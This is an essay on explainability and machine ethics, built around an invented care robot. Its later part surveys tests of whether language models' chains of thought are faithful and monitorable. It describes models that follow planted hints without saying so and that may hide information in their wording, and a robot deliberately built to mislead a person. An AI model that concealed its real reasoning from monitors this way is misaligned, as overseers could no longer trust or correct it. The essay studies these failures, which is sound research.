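# What explaining AI and robot reasoning can contribute to safe and moral behaviour

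## What it means for a machine to explain its reasoning

Machine explainability research aims to make the decisions of computer systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or live with the results. The related field of machine ethics looks for constraints that keep a system's behaviour morally acceptable. People often combine the two by demanding that a robot or AI system that affects someone's life be able to give its reasons and name the values it aimed to serve. It is harder to say how meeting that demand would affect the system's conduct, partly because "reasons" can mean several things that do not always match in practice.

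An invented case may help to distinguish them. A care robot works in the flat of an 81-year-old woman who takes a heart tablet every morning. At eight o'clock it reminds her to take it. She refuses, because the tablets make her dizzy and she wants a day without them, and she asks the robot not to tell her daughter. Twenty minutes later, the daughter gets a message that her mother has refused her heart medicine.

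### Explanation, justification and prediction

An explanation is an account of what led a system to act as it did. In this case, it might be that the robot's software follows a table of rules, one of which alerts the family contact whenever the patient refuses a medicine the pharmacy has marked as critical, as it had marked this one. The speech software stored the woman's request for silence, but as a free-text note that none of the rules use.

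A justification is an account of the norms or values that are meant to make an act right, whether or not they caused it. The manufacturer could offer a decent justification for the alert: a missed heart tablet can put the woman in hospital, her daughter is the person best placed to help, and preventing serious harm matters more than keeping a confidence. The designers may even have had this argument in mind when they wrote the rule. But the robot did not weigh the woman's privacy against her health that morning. The justification could therefore be sound without being part of the explanation, just as it would be sound if a software fault had sent the message by accident.

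A system's moral intent in a given act is the norm its builders meant it to serve, as set out in its design or its reasoning. For the alert, that norm is protecting the patient's health. If the daughter knows the moral intent, she knows what the rule is for, but not whether it is a good rule or whether it triggered the alert.

People can predict what a robot will do without knowing how it works. After a month of watching, the daughter might correctly predict whether the robot will send a message tomorrow if the woman refuses a vitamin pill. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor borrows Daniel Dennett's point that people predict complicated software well enough by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, a word processor "believes" that a word has another spelling and "wants" to correct it. This works even if nobody thinks it is literally true, though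 for repairing defects Moor recommends looking at the design or the physical machinery instead. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) similarly argue in *What Does the Robot Think?* that an observer's mental model of a robot need not be entirely accurate so long as it predicts what the robot does.

But a rough model is good enough only until the situation changes, as it did when the woman asked for silence. Anyone who thought of the robot as a discreet helper would have expected it to keep quiet.

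### Four terms for judging an explanation

Transparency is the degree to which a given audience can find out how a system decides. The care robot may be completely transparent to an engineer who can read its rule table, but the woman, who can only listen to what it says, doesn't learn about the rule until her daughter rings.

An explanation is faithful when it matches the process that produced the act. Suppose the woman asks the robot why it told, and it replies that it thought hard about her privacy but decided that her health came first. This answer is considerate but false, because the robot never weighed the two. An unfaithful explanation may well even contain the best available justification for the act.

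A post-hoc explanation is produced after the decision, by a separate method or in a second answer. The robot's reply is post-hoc if a language program writes it using only the fact that an alert went out. Post-hoc explanations can be faithful, but someone has to check that they are, because the program that writes the explanation is not the one that made the decision.

A system is interpretable by design if its builders made it so that people can read the decision procedure itself, with no separate explainer. The care robot's rule table is an example. Since people read the procedure directly, there is no separate explanation that could differ from it. But they still have to read it, and being able to inspect a table with four thousand rules would not help the daughter much.

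Many language models write out text while they work towards an answer or an action, which researchers call the chain of thought. This text comes before the act, so it is not a post hoc explanation, but it is still an output of the model and does not directly show the decision procedure. Its monitorability is how well a reader can use it to tell what the model is doing and detect misconduct.

### Safe acts and moral acts

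Here, an act is safe when it keeps the risk of injury, illness or serious loss low. It is moral when it follows defensible norms for how to treat people, including norms about consent, honesty, privacy and fairness as well as harm. The alert was probably safe, because the daughter telephoned and the woman may have taken her tablet after all. It is much less clear that the alert was moral, because a competent adult had made a decision about her own body and asked for it to stay private. A robot that accepted her refusal and kept quiet would have a strong moral case, but its silence would be less safe because she might have a stroke that afternoon.

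A group of British researchers, lawyers and industry people ran into the same tension when they drew up five rules for those who design, sell and use robots. They met in September 2010 at a retreat held by two funding bodies, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), and their rules are known as the EPSRC Principles of Robotics. In the formally published version, *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), the third principle treats robots as products that must be safe and secure. The commentary on the second principle discusses a care robot that gathers information about a vulnerable person round the clock and sends it to hospitals. They write that the medical benefit has to be balanced against the person's privacy and her right to control her own life, for example by refusing treatment. They suggest off-switches and limits on how long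 anyone keeps the data, but give no formula for the balance.

Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics commentary on safety, robots as products, and responsibility*, objects that safety is only "a minimum ethical goal" and that good design should aim higher. This seems right for hazards such as a robot catching fire or crushing a hand. It fits less well when the person at risk has chosen the risk, because the moral act may then be the less safe one, and safety is no longer a minimum that every moral act must meet.

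### How much ethics is in the machine

What an explanation can contain depends on what the machine has inside it, and Moor's classes of ethical machine are a convenient way to sort this out. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right sum or a cockpit alarm that warns of the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent makes such judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. (Moor puts a weaker class underneath, machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, and a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is enough to qualify.)

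The care robot is an implicit agent. The people who wrote its rule either settled the conflict between health and privacy or failed to notice it, and the robot follows the rule. A faithful explanation of the alert will therefore cite the rule and a pharmacy label, but the people who wrote the rule will have to explain the values behind it. If the robot had a further rule that checked for requests for privacy and ranked them against medical risk, it would be somewhat closer to an explicit agent. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between the two may be a matter of degree.

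Moor thinks researchers should aim for explicit agents. He prefers to test them by asking them to justify their decisions, rather than by comparing those decisions with human ones, because humans disagree about ethics. If a robot's justifications are at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that counts as evidence that it is competent in that area. But the test also needs assurance that the justifications are faithful, meaning that the stated reasons actually produced the decisions. If a separate program writes the justifications afterwards, they are evidence about that program rather than about how the robot decides.

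### Being open about being a machine

The fourth EPSRC principle concerns transparency. Under its semi-legal wording, robots are manufactured artefacts, deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users are forbidden, and "their machine nature should be transparent". The version for general readers refers to the illusion of emotions and intent. Boden and colleagues had in mind a manufacturer who claims that a robot toy has needs that cost money, once its owner has grown attached to it. They accepted that a robot may give the impression of intelligence, provided that its owner can "lift the curtain" and find out what it is and perhaps what its makers built it to do. They found this the hardest of the five rules to word, and left open whether it should mean a bar-code on the casing, a public register or something else.

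Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, says the principle aims to keep people from overinvesting in their machines, for example by hiring a house sitter so that the robot will not be lonely. She answers two objections. Some roboticists say that a companion robot must deceive people to comfort them. Bryson thinks this should be tested by experiment and doubts that it is true, since people become deeply attached to characters they know are fictional. Others object that the principle rules out robots that are more than ordinary machines. She replies that an artefact has an author whatever its abilities, and that if AI ever did change what it means to be a machine, telling people so would satisfy the principle.

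All this concerns what the robot is and explains little about why it did a particular thing. The woman in the flat may know that she is talking to a product without knowing that a refusal triggers a message. Wortham and colleagues extend the fourth principle from what a robot is to why it acts as it does. They argue that humans learned to read other minds among humans and animals, and that the assumptions that work there may fail with a robot, so its designers have to make its workings plain. They think this matters most in places such as care homes and hospitals, where the people around the robot may be vulnerable, and in high-risk settings where a misreading is dangerous.

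### Why constraints and explanations might need each other

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) gives the most developed argument that the two belong together. Its example is a hospital robot that looks after three patients in separate rooms and has to recharge its battery. A patient can call the robot, but the call does not indicate how urgent the task is, because patients would otherwise be tempted to claim the highest urgency every time. The robot can either answer or recharge, and it has only probabilities for whether the call is for something like a glass of water or a resuscitation.

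A designer could give every outcome a value and let the robot maximise the expected total. Baum and colleagues reject this as a complete solution. If further emergencies are likely enough, the sum can tell the robot to leave a dying patient and charge up for the later ones, and at least some ethicists would call that wrong. Even those who disagree might not want to build such a robot, since nobody who saw it turn round and leave would trust it. So they add explicit moral principles, ranked by importance. For every situation compatible with what the robot knows, and every principle that applies there, the software constructs an argument for the options which that principle permits. It then scores each option:

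score = sum of (probability of the situation × weight of the principle) + expected utility

The robot takes the option with the highest score and stores the whole network of arguments, from which an explanation can later come.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot's battery is low. One principle, with weight 100, requires the robot to answer urgent calls. Another, with weight 5, requires it to recharge when the call is trivial and the battery would not last the trip there and back. The expected utility is 2 for answering and 6 for recharging. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the call is a resuscitation, answering scores 10 + 2 = 12 and recharging scores 4.5 + 6 = 10.5, so the robot goes to the patient. If the chance is 5 per cent and the utilities are kept fixed for simplicity, the scores are 7 and 10.75, so the robot recharges, and in one such case in twenty it leaves someone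 who needed resuscitation.

Baum and colleagues argue that the constraints need explanations because a robot with incomplete information will sometimes do the morally worse thing even if its principles are excellent. A relative in the corridor cannot tell whether the robot made a reasonable guess, had a broken sensor or followed a callous rule, and so has no good grounds for trusting it until somebody can show what it based its decision on. The researchers also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which even experts struggled to understand the software's behaviour, as a case where people need explanations to tell deliberate misconduct from malfunction.

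Speith (2023), in *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, argues that building moral principles into a system in turn makes better explanations possible, because they can refer to moral considerations and so help people trust the system as far as it deserves. The explanation "Recharging scored higher" is faithful, but a relative can judge little from it. She can dispute a fuller one: "An urgent call was unlikely, so the rule about answering and the rule about the battery came out almost level, and the practical gain from recharging decided it." In a robot of this sort, explanation and justification largely coincide, since the arguments for the act also produced it. Baum and colleagues add that a person could also predict the robot's choice by working through the same arguments independently.

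They acknowledge that nobody can verify whether such a robot will always attempt a rescue when there is the slightest hope, and they claim only that its behaviour is always "justifiable". That is a modest claim, because the justification depends on whatever weights the designers chose. They want stronger guarantees for autonomous weapons and trading systems. They leave two problems to later research. The first is how to turn the stored network into an explanation that people can use. The second is that if part of the robot is a learned black box, the arguments may have to be constructed afterwards, from outside the robot, and may then not reflect its true reasons.

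The word "need" also seems too strong in some cases. People trust cash machines without an explanation because the machines do the same few things reliably and somebody has tested them. Engineers can write a specification, an explicit statement of what a system must and must not do, and then verify the system, which means showing by proof or exhaustive check that it or a model of it complies. Wortham and colleagues treat this as a separate matter from whether onlookers understand the robot. Where verification is possible, constraints can give people a good deal of trust in a robot without any explanation. Baum and colleagues' argument is strongest in open situations, where verification is not possible and the robot has to guess.

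### Five routes from an explanation to better conduct

An explanation changes what happens only if someone or something acts on it. Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, lists several uses, including finding the source of errors, adjusting defective moral capacities, keeping humans in control and attributing responsibility. The possibilities fall into five groups, according to who acts on the explanation and when.

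Explaining its reasoning can change the robot's own choice, if it has to state its reasons before it sends the alert and those reasons include the woman's request. It can let a nurse or a second program stop the message, if either reads the explanation in time. It can show an engineer what to change, by revealing that no rule takes the request into account. It can correct users' reliance on the robot, so that the woman knows what it will pass on and the daughter does not take the absence of alerts as proof that all is well. It can also help people hold someone to account, by showing whether the manufacturer, the pharmacy or the daughter who entered her own number made the choice that overrode the woman's wishes, though whether anyone owes the woman such an account is disputed.

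## Robots whose plans and rules can be read

A robot that decides by explicit rules can record which rule it applied and what it took to be true at the time. It can then use that record to explain its decision. Researchers have built such robots in several ways, which differ mainly in what the robot records and therefore in which questions it can answer.

### A plan that logs every step

*Instinct* (Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson, 2019) describes a planner of the same name for small, cheap robots. Several times a second, the planner checks the robot's sensor readings against a fixed plan and picks what to do next, rather than working out a whole course of action in advance. The top level of the plan consists of drives, which are roughly the goals the robot can pursue. Each drive has a priority and a releaser, meaning a set of conditions that must hold before the drive can run. In every cycle,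 the planner gives control to the highest-priority drive whose conditions hold, then works down through that drive's sub-plan until it reaches an action such as turning the wheels.

R5, a low-cost tracked robot that searches a space for people, has a plan with six drives. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, list them from the highest priority down:

| Drive | What releases it | What the robot does |
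|---|---|---|
| Sleep | An obstacle is close, and the robot is not busy confirming a person | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead |
| Detect Human | It has moved on since the last person, something is close ahead, and the heat sensor triggers | Moves and flashes lights so that the person will move too |
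| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors pick up an obstacle | Reverses and turns to the clearer side |
| Roam | The robot is not sleeping | Drives about, steering round obstacles |

(Sleep starts with a very low priority, which climbs steadily until the robot has slept.)

Suppose R5 stops beside a wall. A bystander can't tell whether it is saving its battery or has a jammed motor, but the log shows which. The planner sends a message whenever a plan element runs, succeeds, fails, meets an error, is still in progress or reads a sense. A server receives these messages over wifi, replaces their numeric codes with names, and saves each one with a timestamp in milliseconds. If the entries show Sleep running and the distance reading that triggered it, R5 stopped to save its battery. This explanation is faithful because the entries come from the same program that stopped the robot.

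Few people could follow the log as it arrives, since a planner of this type may call thousands of plan elements a minute. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) therefore presents ABOD3, which draws the plan as a diagram. Each element flashes when the planner calls it and then slowly dims, so a viewer can trace the last few steps. Users can hide branches, so a visitor can see only the drives while an engineer opens up the individual actions. Onlookers who saw the display understood R5 better. Such live data also helped the builders find out why R5 occasionally hit an obstacle for no visible reason. They watched the robot and the trace together and found that two drives were interfering with each other.

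The log shows little about values, though. R5 sleeps only near an obstacle because people could trip over a robot asleep in the middle of a room. The researchers explain this safety purpose in their description of the plan, but the log records only that an obstacle was close.

### Three rules for the care robot

The care robot in the flat ignored the woman's request for silence because none of its rules used that request. Suppose the manufacturer rewrites the rule table to take four inputs: whether she refused the dose, whether missing it is likely to harm her, whether she asked for privacy, and whether her daughter is reachable.

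| Rule | Conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dose refused, harm likely, daughter reachable | Alert the daughter, even against a privacy request |
| 2 | Any other refusal | Remind the woman |
| 3 | Anything else | Wait |

That morning, all four inputs are true, so Rule 1 applies. When the woman asks, "Why did you tell her?", the robot can take its answer from the record: "You refused your tablet, missing it was likely to harm you, and I could reach your daughter. When those three things are true, I alert her, even if you have asked me not to." The robot can tell the woman that it overrode her privacy because the rule names that value.

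The robot would overstate its reasoning if it claimed to have weighed her privacy that morning. Four yes-or-no inputs make sixteen possible situations, of which two lead to an alert, six to a reminder and eight to waiting. Whether she has asked for privacy doesn't change the action in any of them. The manufacturer weighed her privacy when it wrote "even against a privacy request", so a faithful answer has to present that ranking as part of the rule. It would also help the woman to know that asking for privacy doesn't change what the robot does.

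### Why this and not that

Her other question, "Why did you not just remind me?", calls for a comparison. Work on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents offers one way to answer it. These programs store their beliefs, their goals and the plans they have committed to. According to the review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), such an agent typically logs its past mental states along with its actions, and an algorithm later selects the beliefs and goals that belong in the explanation.

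*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how to select the reasons to include in an explanation. The agent's goals and plans form a tree whose leaves are actions. To answer "Why did you do X?", the software collects the goals above X, the conditions that made X possible or ruled out alternatives, and the agent's preferences for the options it chose over others that were available. To answer "Why X instead of F?", it leaves out whatever X and F have in common. In the paper's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a better coffee machine was out of her office. If someone asks why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's, the explanation includes only that it had its own card and preferred to use that one.

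For the care robot, the top of the tree would be the goal of getting the woman to take her morning medicine. Below that, a branch for refusals offers two actions, alerting and reminding. Both actions serve the goal and both follow a refusal, so the answer leaves out the goal and the refusal. It includes only that harm was likely, that the daughter was reachable, and that the robot prefers alerting to reminding when it can do either. Winikoff notes that designers can also attach values to the options. If they label alerting "protects health" and "breaks a confidence", the robot can say: "Missing the tablet was likely to harm you and I could reach your daughter. In that case I put your health above your privacy."

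That last sentence depends on how the programmer set up the choice. Winikoff's method reports a preference only if at least two options were open. In the three-rule table, Rule 2 covers only the refusals that Rule 1 doesn't cover, so when Rule 1 applies, the robot has no other option. If the programmer copies the table into the tree in that form, the robot sends the same alert on the same mornings, but its answer to the woman's second question contains only the two conditions. The answer no longer mentions her privacy, because the value judgement is now contained in the order of the rows.

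The software can also compare the act with the wrong alternative, because people often leave the alternative unstated. The woman who asks "Why did you tell her?" may mean "Why did you not keep quiet?" The answer should then include the refusal after all, since no rule lets the robot wait after a refusal. Winikoff found this problem with a pancake-making robot. The software compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation in that case, and he suggests that tossing may not have occurred to them.

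### Governors

An ethical governor is a separate module that checks what the rest of the robot proposes to do. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces the idea to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, who designed one for autonomous weapons. Arkin's governor intercepts any command that involves lethal force, turns the available information into logical statements, and compares them with prohibitions and obligations taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the command breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet, the governor vetoes it. Otherwise it looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release point that is most likely to hit the target with the least damage to anything else.

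Shim and Arkin later applied the design to health care. Their governor monitors a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. The disease can take away control of the face, so the caregiver misses the patient's expressions and their relationship suffers. The governor turns cues such as raised voices into logical statements, then uses rules to select a remark or gesture to calm things down.

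ETHAN, which Dennis and Fisher helped to build, combines a governor of this sort with a BDI agent. In their case study, a planner for an unmanned aircraft proposes several plans and labels each one with the principles it would break, such as a rule of the air or the ban on colliding with people. The agent then ranks the plans by an ethical policy that depends on the context. If the aircraft breaks a rule of the air, it does so because every other proposed plan was worse, and the recorded labels support this explanation. Researchers have also proved that ETHAN follows its policy.

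Records like these explain well why the governor allowed an action, and they show how the designers ranked different values. But Dennis and Fisher point out that most such systems only react to what another program suggests. If the care robot's planner never proposes phoning the pharmacy to ask whether one missed tablet matters, the governor can't choose that option, and even a complete record of its reasoning won't mention it.

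### Simulating each action before choosing

The roboticist Alan Winfield took a different approach. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) explains it with the example of a pedestrian who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A bystander can step in only because she can foresee the fall. Winfield's group gave a robot a similar ability by running a simulator inside it, with models of the surroundings, the robot and anyone nearby, and a copy of the robot's own controller. They call this a consequence engine. Every half second it tries out about 30 possible next actions, predicts where everyone will end up, and scores the danger to each party, with 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

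A rule then filters the actions. In the version that Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, set out, the robot takes one of its ordinary safe actions if the human is equally safe whatever it does. If not, it takes the action that is least unsafe for the human. With four actions, the scores might be:

| Action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
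| Stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 |
| Cut across the human's path | 4 | 4 |

The rows differ in how safe the human is, so the robot cuts across her path. The engine also scored the actions it rejected, so the record already contains the answer to "Why did you not just stand still?", which is that she would have fallen.

The group tested the idea with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans. When one "human" headed for the hole, the robot diverted it every time. When two did, it saved at least one of them in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Winfield reports that the robot often dithered between the two, because it could change its decision every half second. In one run it could easily have reached the second "human" but did not, and both fell in. Each decision in such a run has a good explanation, which is that the chosen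 action had the best score at that moment. The failure lies in the sequence of decisions, so a reader who checks the entries one at a time will miss it.

Dennis and colleagues report that the robots in these experiments didn't run the if-then rule. They gave each action a weighted sum of scores for its closeness to the goal, the danger to the robot, the danger to the "humans" and its distance from them, then chose the action with the highest total. With suitable weights, this method behaves like the rule, so the rule would have described the robot's conduct fairly well even though the robot didn't use it to choose actions. The robot also couldn't answer questions. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield concedes that it "cannot justify those decisions post-hoc". The material for an explanation was there, but nobody had built the part that would turn it into an answer.

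A consequence engine would be less useful in the woman's flat. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can determine the risks to someone's free will, or track what happens to information among families and health workers. An engine might predict the effect of a missed tablet but would have trouble predicting how a mother and daughter will get on after the message.

### The dark side of ethical robots

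The ability to predict what people will do, and what is bad for them, can also be used to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two humanoid robots and a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides the ball. Two spots on the floor, one right and one wrong, replaced the cups. One robot played the human, who didn't know which spot was right. The other robot knew, and could go to either spot, point at either spot or do nothing. About once a second, it predicted where both robots would end up for each of these five options.

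It then gave each outcome a desirability q for the human and another for itself:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the party's final distance from the wrong spot. A human who ends up on the wrong spot (d = 0) gets about 0.08, while one who ends up a metre away gets almost 1. A single line of code combines the two values into the total that the robot maximises, and the researchers ran three versions of it:

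- ethical: total = q for the human
- competitive: total = q for the robot
- aggressive: total = −(q for the human)

The ethical robot waved its arms towards the right spot whenever the human headed for the wrong one, and otherwise left her alone. The competitive robot went to the right spot itself and ignored her. With the minus sign in place, −0.08 is greater than −1, so the aggressive robot pointed to the wrong spot when she was heading for the right one, and did nothing when she was already heading for the wrong one.

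The three robots are equally readable. Each could faithfully explain its pointing in terms of predictions and scores, and the aggressive robot's explanation would be as complete as the ethical one's. An engineer with access to the code would quickly find the minus sign, which is a real advantage over a system that nobody can inspect, but the player sees only the robot's pointing.

The experiment doesn't show how often the robot's pointing would fool a real person, because the stand-in for the human had instructions to follow it. I think Vanderelst and Winfield's main argument still holds, because it concerns the machinery a helpful robot needs. Such a robot has to know what people want and how they will react, and someone who wants to exploit them could use the same knowledge.

 

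The same is true of the care robot's table, where changing one entry in Rule 1 could send the news of a refusal to an insurer instead of the daughter.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed the check. They thought this feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that the problem calls for legislation. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield had come to think the risk of someone compromising a robot's ethics was so great that he seriously doubted whether driverless cars and other safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all.

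### Where readable rules stop being readable

Even honest designers face difficulties as the number of rules grows. The care robot's four inputs give sixteen situations, but ten yes-or-no inputs would give 1,024. Dennis and Fisher mention GenEth, a system that uses ethicists' judgements to learn when one action is preferable to another. The principle it learned in a fairly simple case study divided the possibilities into 13 regions. The simulated robot in that study had actions such as reminding a patient, notifying an overseer and recharging itself. Instinct can hold 255 plan elements on R5's small circuit board and up to 65,535 on a PC. Theodorou and colleagues warn that showing users everything at once would make a system unusable.

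Contrastive answers help with some of this. Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees and found that the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten parts. Length may also matter to listeners. In two of the six scenarios in his survey of 104 people, those who got full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who got none. But a short answer about one morning won't tell the daughter what the robot will do next month. To predict that, she still needs some understanding of the whole table.

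Another difficulty is that a readable rule can depend on inputs whose origins are hidden. Rule 1 treats "harm likely" as a fact, but the robot may get it from a model trained on thousands of patients' records. The explanation "missing it was likely to harm you" would then match what the rule received, but the most important step, how the model predicted harm, would remain hidden. R5 has a simpler version of the problem. Its Detect Human drive relies on a heat sensor that an animal can also trigger, so the log might show a confirmed person when a dog had walked past. Dennis and Fisher found that case studies mostly avoid the issue by using very simple perception or by supplying the facts in advance, and Arkin's group openly assumed that the weapon could identify its targets accurately despite "the fog of war". Dennis and Fisher propose separate modules to collect the evidence on each ethical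 feature, with a readable arbiter that reasons over the results. An investigator could then at least tell whether the evidence or the rule was at fault.

Learned rules can still be readable. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, favour inductive logic programming, which learns explicit if-then rules from a small number of examples. One of the systems they survey, EthEl, has nearly the same job as the care robot. It reminds an elderly patient to take her medicine while respecting several ethical duties. It gives each duty a weight, adds up how well each action satisfies the duties, and picks the action with the highest total.

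Here the values are expressed as numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that alerting the daughter earns 8 points for health and loses 5 for privacy, while reminding earns 2 points for health and loses none. Alerting wins by 3 points to 2. If the designers had set the loss of privacy at 7, reminding would have won by 2 points to 1. The robot can report all of this accurately, but the calculation doesn't explain why the loss of privacy was set at 5 points rather than 7. To find out, the woman would have to ask the people who chose the figure, and they may have picked it because it gave sensible results in testing.

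### A readable check on an unreadable system

Many newer systems, including language models, have no rule table to read. One response is to put a readable layer around them. In *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) propose a governor that takes a black box's decision and searches explicitly coded legal and ethical rules for a justification. The paper outlines a research programme and does not present a working system. They compare the black box to human intuition, because on many psychological accounts people act on intuition first and find reasons later. They argue that society can accept this if the reasons meet its standards.

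Suppose a language model runs the care robot and proposes the alert, and a governor checks the proposal against the three-rule table. Anyone can read in the record that Rule 1 permitted the message. In the terms used here, the governor supplies a justification, and it also explains why the robot let the message go out. However, the record doesn't explain why the model proposed the message. Perhaps the model had picked up on the woman's dizziness, or perhaps it tends to report everything to relatives. The check can still improve the robot's conduct, because the governor can block any proposal that the rules don't support, whatever led the model to make it.

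A language model could also put the log into words. In Winikoff's study, software selected the contents of each explanation and a person then wrote them out in English. If a model did the writing, the rules and the log would stay readable, but someone would have to check the model's sentences against the log.

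## Whether an explanation matches what the system did

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the care robot's rule table with a language model. The woman refuses her tablet and asks the robot to keep quiet about it, but it still sends her daughter the message. There is no rule to read back to her, because the model learned its behaviour from examples and stores it in billions of numbers. An engineer could print out every one of those numbers without finding out why the robot sent the message. The explanation has to come from somewhere else, and it may be false.

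One common kind of explanation comes from a separate program that changes the model's inputs and measures how the output changes. Another comes from the model itself, either in its chain of thought or in its answer when someone later asks why.

### Scoring the inputs

A feature attribution gives each input a score for its share in one prediction. The two best-known methods are LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. Both can be applied to the input "harm likely" in the care robot's old rule table, if that input came from a model trained on patients' records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model looks at two things and gives these chances of harm:

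| | Took yesterday's dose | Missed yesterday's dose |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin pill | 5% | 10% |
| Heart tablet | 20% | 60% |

The woman has refused a heart tablet and also missed yesterday's, so her figure is 60 per cent.

SHAP starts from a baseline, here the 5 per cent in the top left corner, and adds her actual details one at a time. The heart tablet raises the prediction by 15 points if it goes in first, but by 50 if it goes in after the missed dose. SHAP averages over all the orders, which gives the heart tablet a score of 32.5 points. The missed dose adds either 5 or 40 points, so it scores 22.5. The two scores add up to 55, the difference between the baseline and her 60 per cent. A score is therefore the average number of points that an input accounts for, compared with a baseline that somebody chose.

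LIME makes many altered copies of the case and gets the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple formula to these predictions, usually a weighted sum, and makes the copies closest to the original count most. The weights in the formula are the explanation. If all four cells of the table counted equally, LIME would also arrive at 32.5 and 22.5, but its formula would be off by 8.75 points in every cell. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that LIME and SHAP both use a simple, readable model to predict a complicated model's behaviour around one case. Both also assume that the inputs' effects simply add up.

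The model in the table treats two missed heart tablets in a row as far worse than either fact alone would suggest, and the woman's SHAP scores don't show this. SHAP would give her the same two scores for a second model that starts at 5 per cent and always adds 32.5 points for a heart tablet and 22.5 for a missed dose. But a patient who misses a single heart tablet gets 37.5 per cent from the second model and 20 per cent from the first. If the robot sends an alert above 30 per cent, the two models treat that patient differently, and nobody could tell from the woman's scores which model her robot uses.

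Attributions do have a firm basis, because they come from measurements of the model rather than a story about it, which is why engineers use them for debugging. But they describe only how the output responds to the inputs, not what happens in between. If "asked for privacy" were one of the inputs and scored close to zero, the woman would learn that her request had barely changed the prediction, but not why.

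### Asking the model itself

A model's own account is easier to follow than a list of scores, and the woman can ask it further questions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. A model can produce a coherent but misleading rationale because it is biased, makes things up, or tends to tell users what they want to hear. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers worse, so the decision it explains may not be the one it would have made otherwise.

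The chain of thought has a better claim to be faithful, since the model writes it before it acts. But Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can still be unfaithful, each of which calls for its own test:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on its answer, and the text supplies plausible grounds for it | Add a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the text mentions the cue |
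| The model needs the extra computation it gets while writing, but the words don't describe that computation | Alter or cut the text, and see whether the answers get worse as they should |
| The model hides information in its choice or order of words | Reword the text without changing its apparent meaning, and see whether performance drops |

A care robot could pass one of these tests and fail another. If it had decided on the alert before writing its chain of thought, rewording that chain of thought would not change the decision, and the robot would pass the third test. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to publish results from a set of tests instead of a single score.

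Some forms of explanation are easy to check. A tester can ask a model which words in a text decided its answer, blank them out and ask the question again. If the model still gives the same answer, those words can't have been decisive. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used self-consistency checks like this and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset, so people can't generally trust a model's explanations of itself. An ordinary answer to "Why did you tell her?" is harder to check because it doesn't identify which words to blank out.

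### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues began a long line of tests in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which the tester introduces a known influence. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a hint, such as "I think the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful account should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the method to models that reason at length before answering. In both studies, models followed hints without mentioning them in their reasoning.

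A switch in a single pair of runs proves little, though. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when it gets the same input twice. The tester therefore needs many runs of each version.

Suppose somebody adds the line "The daughter pays for this service" to the care robot's instructions. With the line, the robot sends the alert in 60 of 100 runs, and without it in 45. Those 45 alerts can happen without any help from the line, so at least 15 of the 60 must be due to it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use this calculation, which comes from epidemiology:

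minimum share influenced = (rate with the line − rate without it) / rate with the line = (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 0.25

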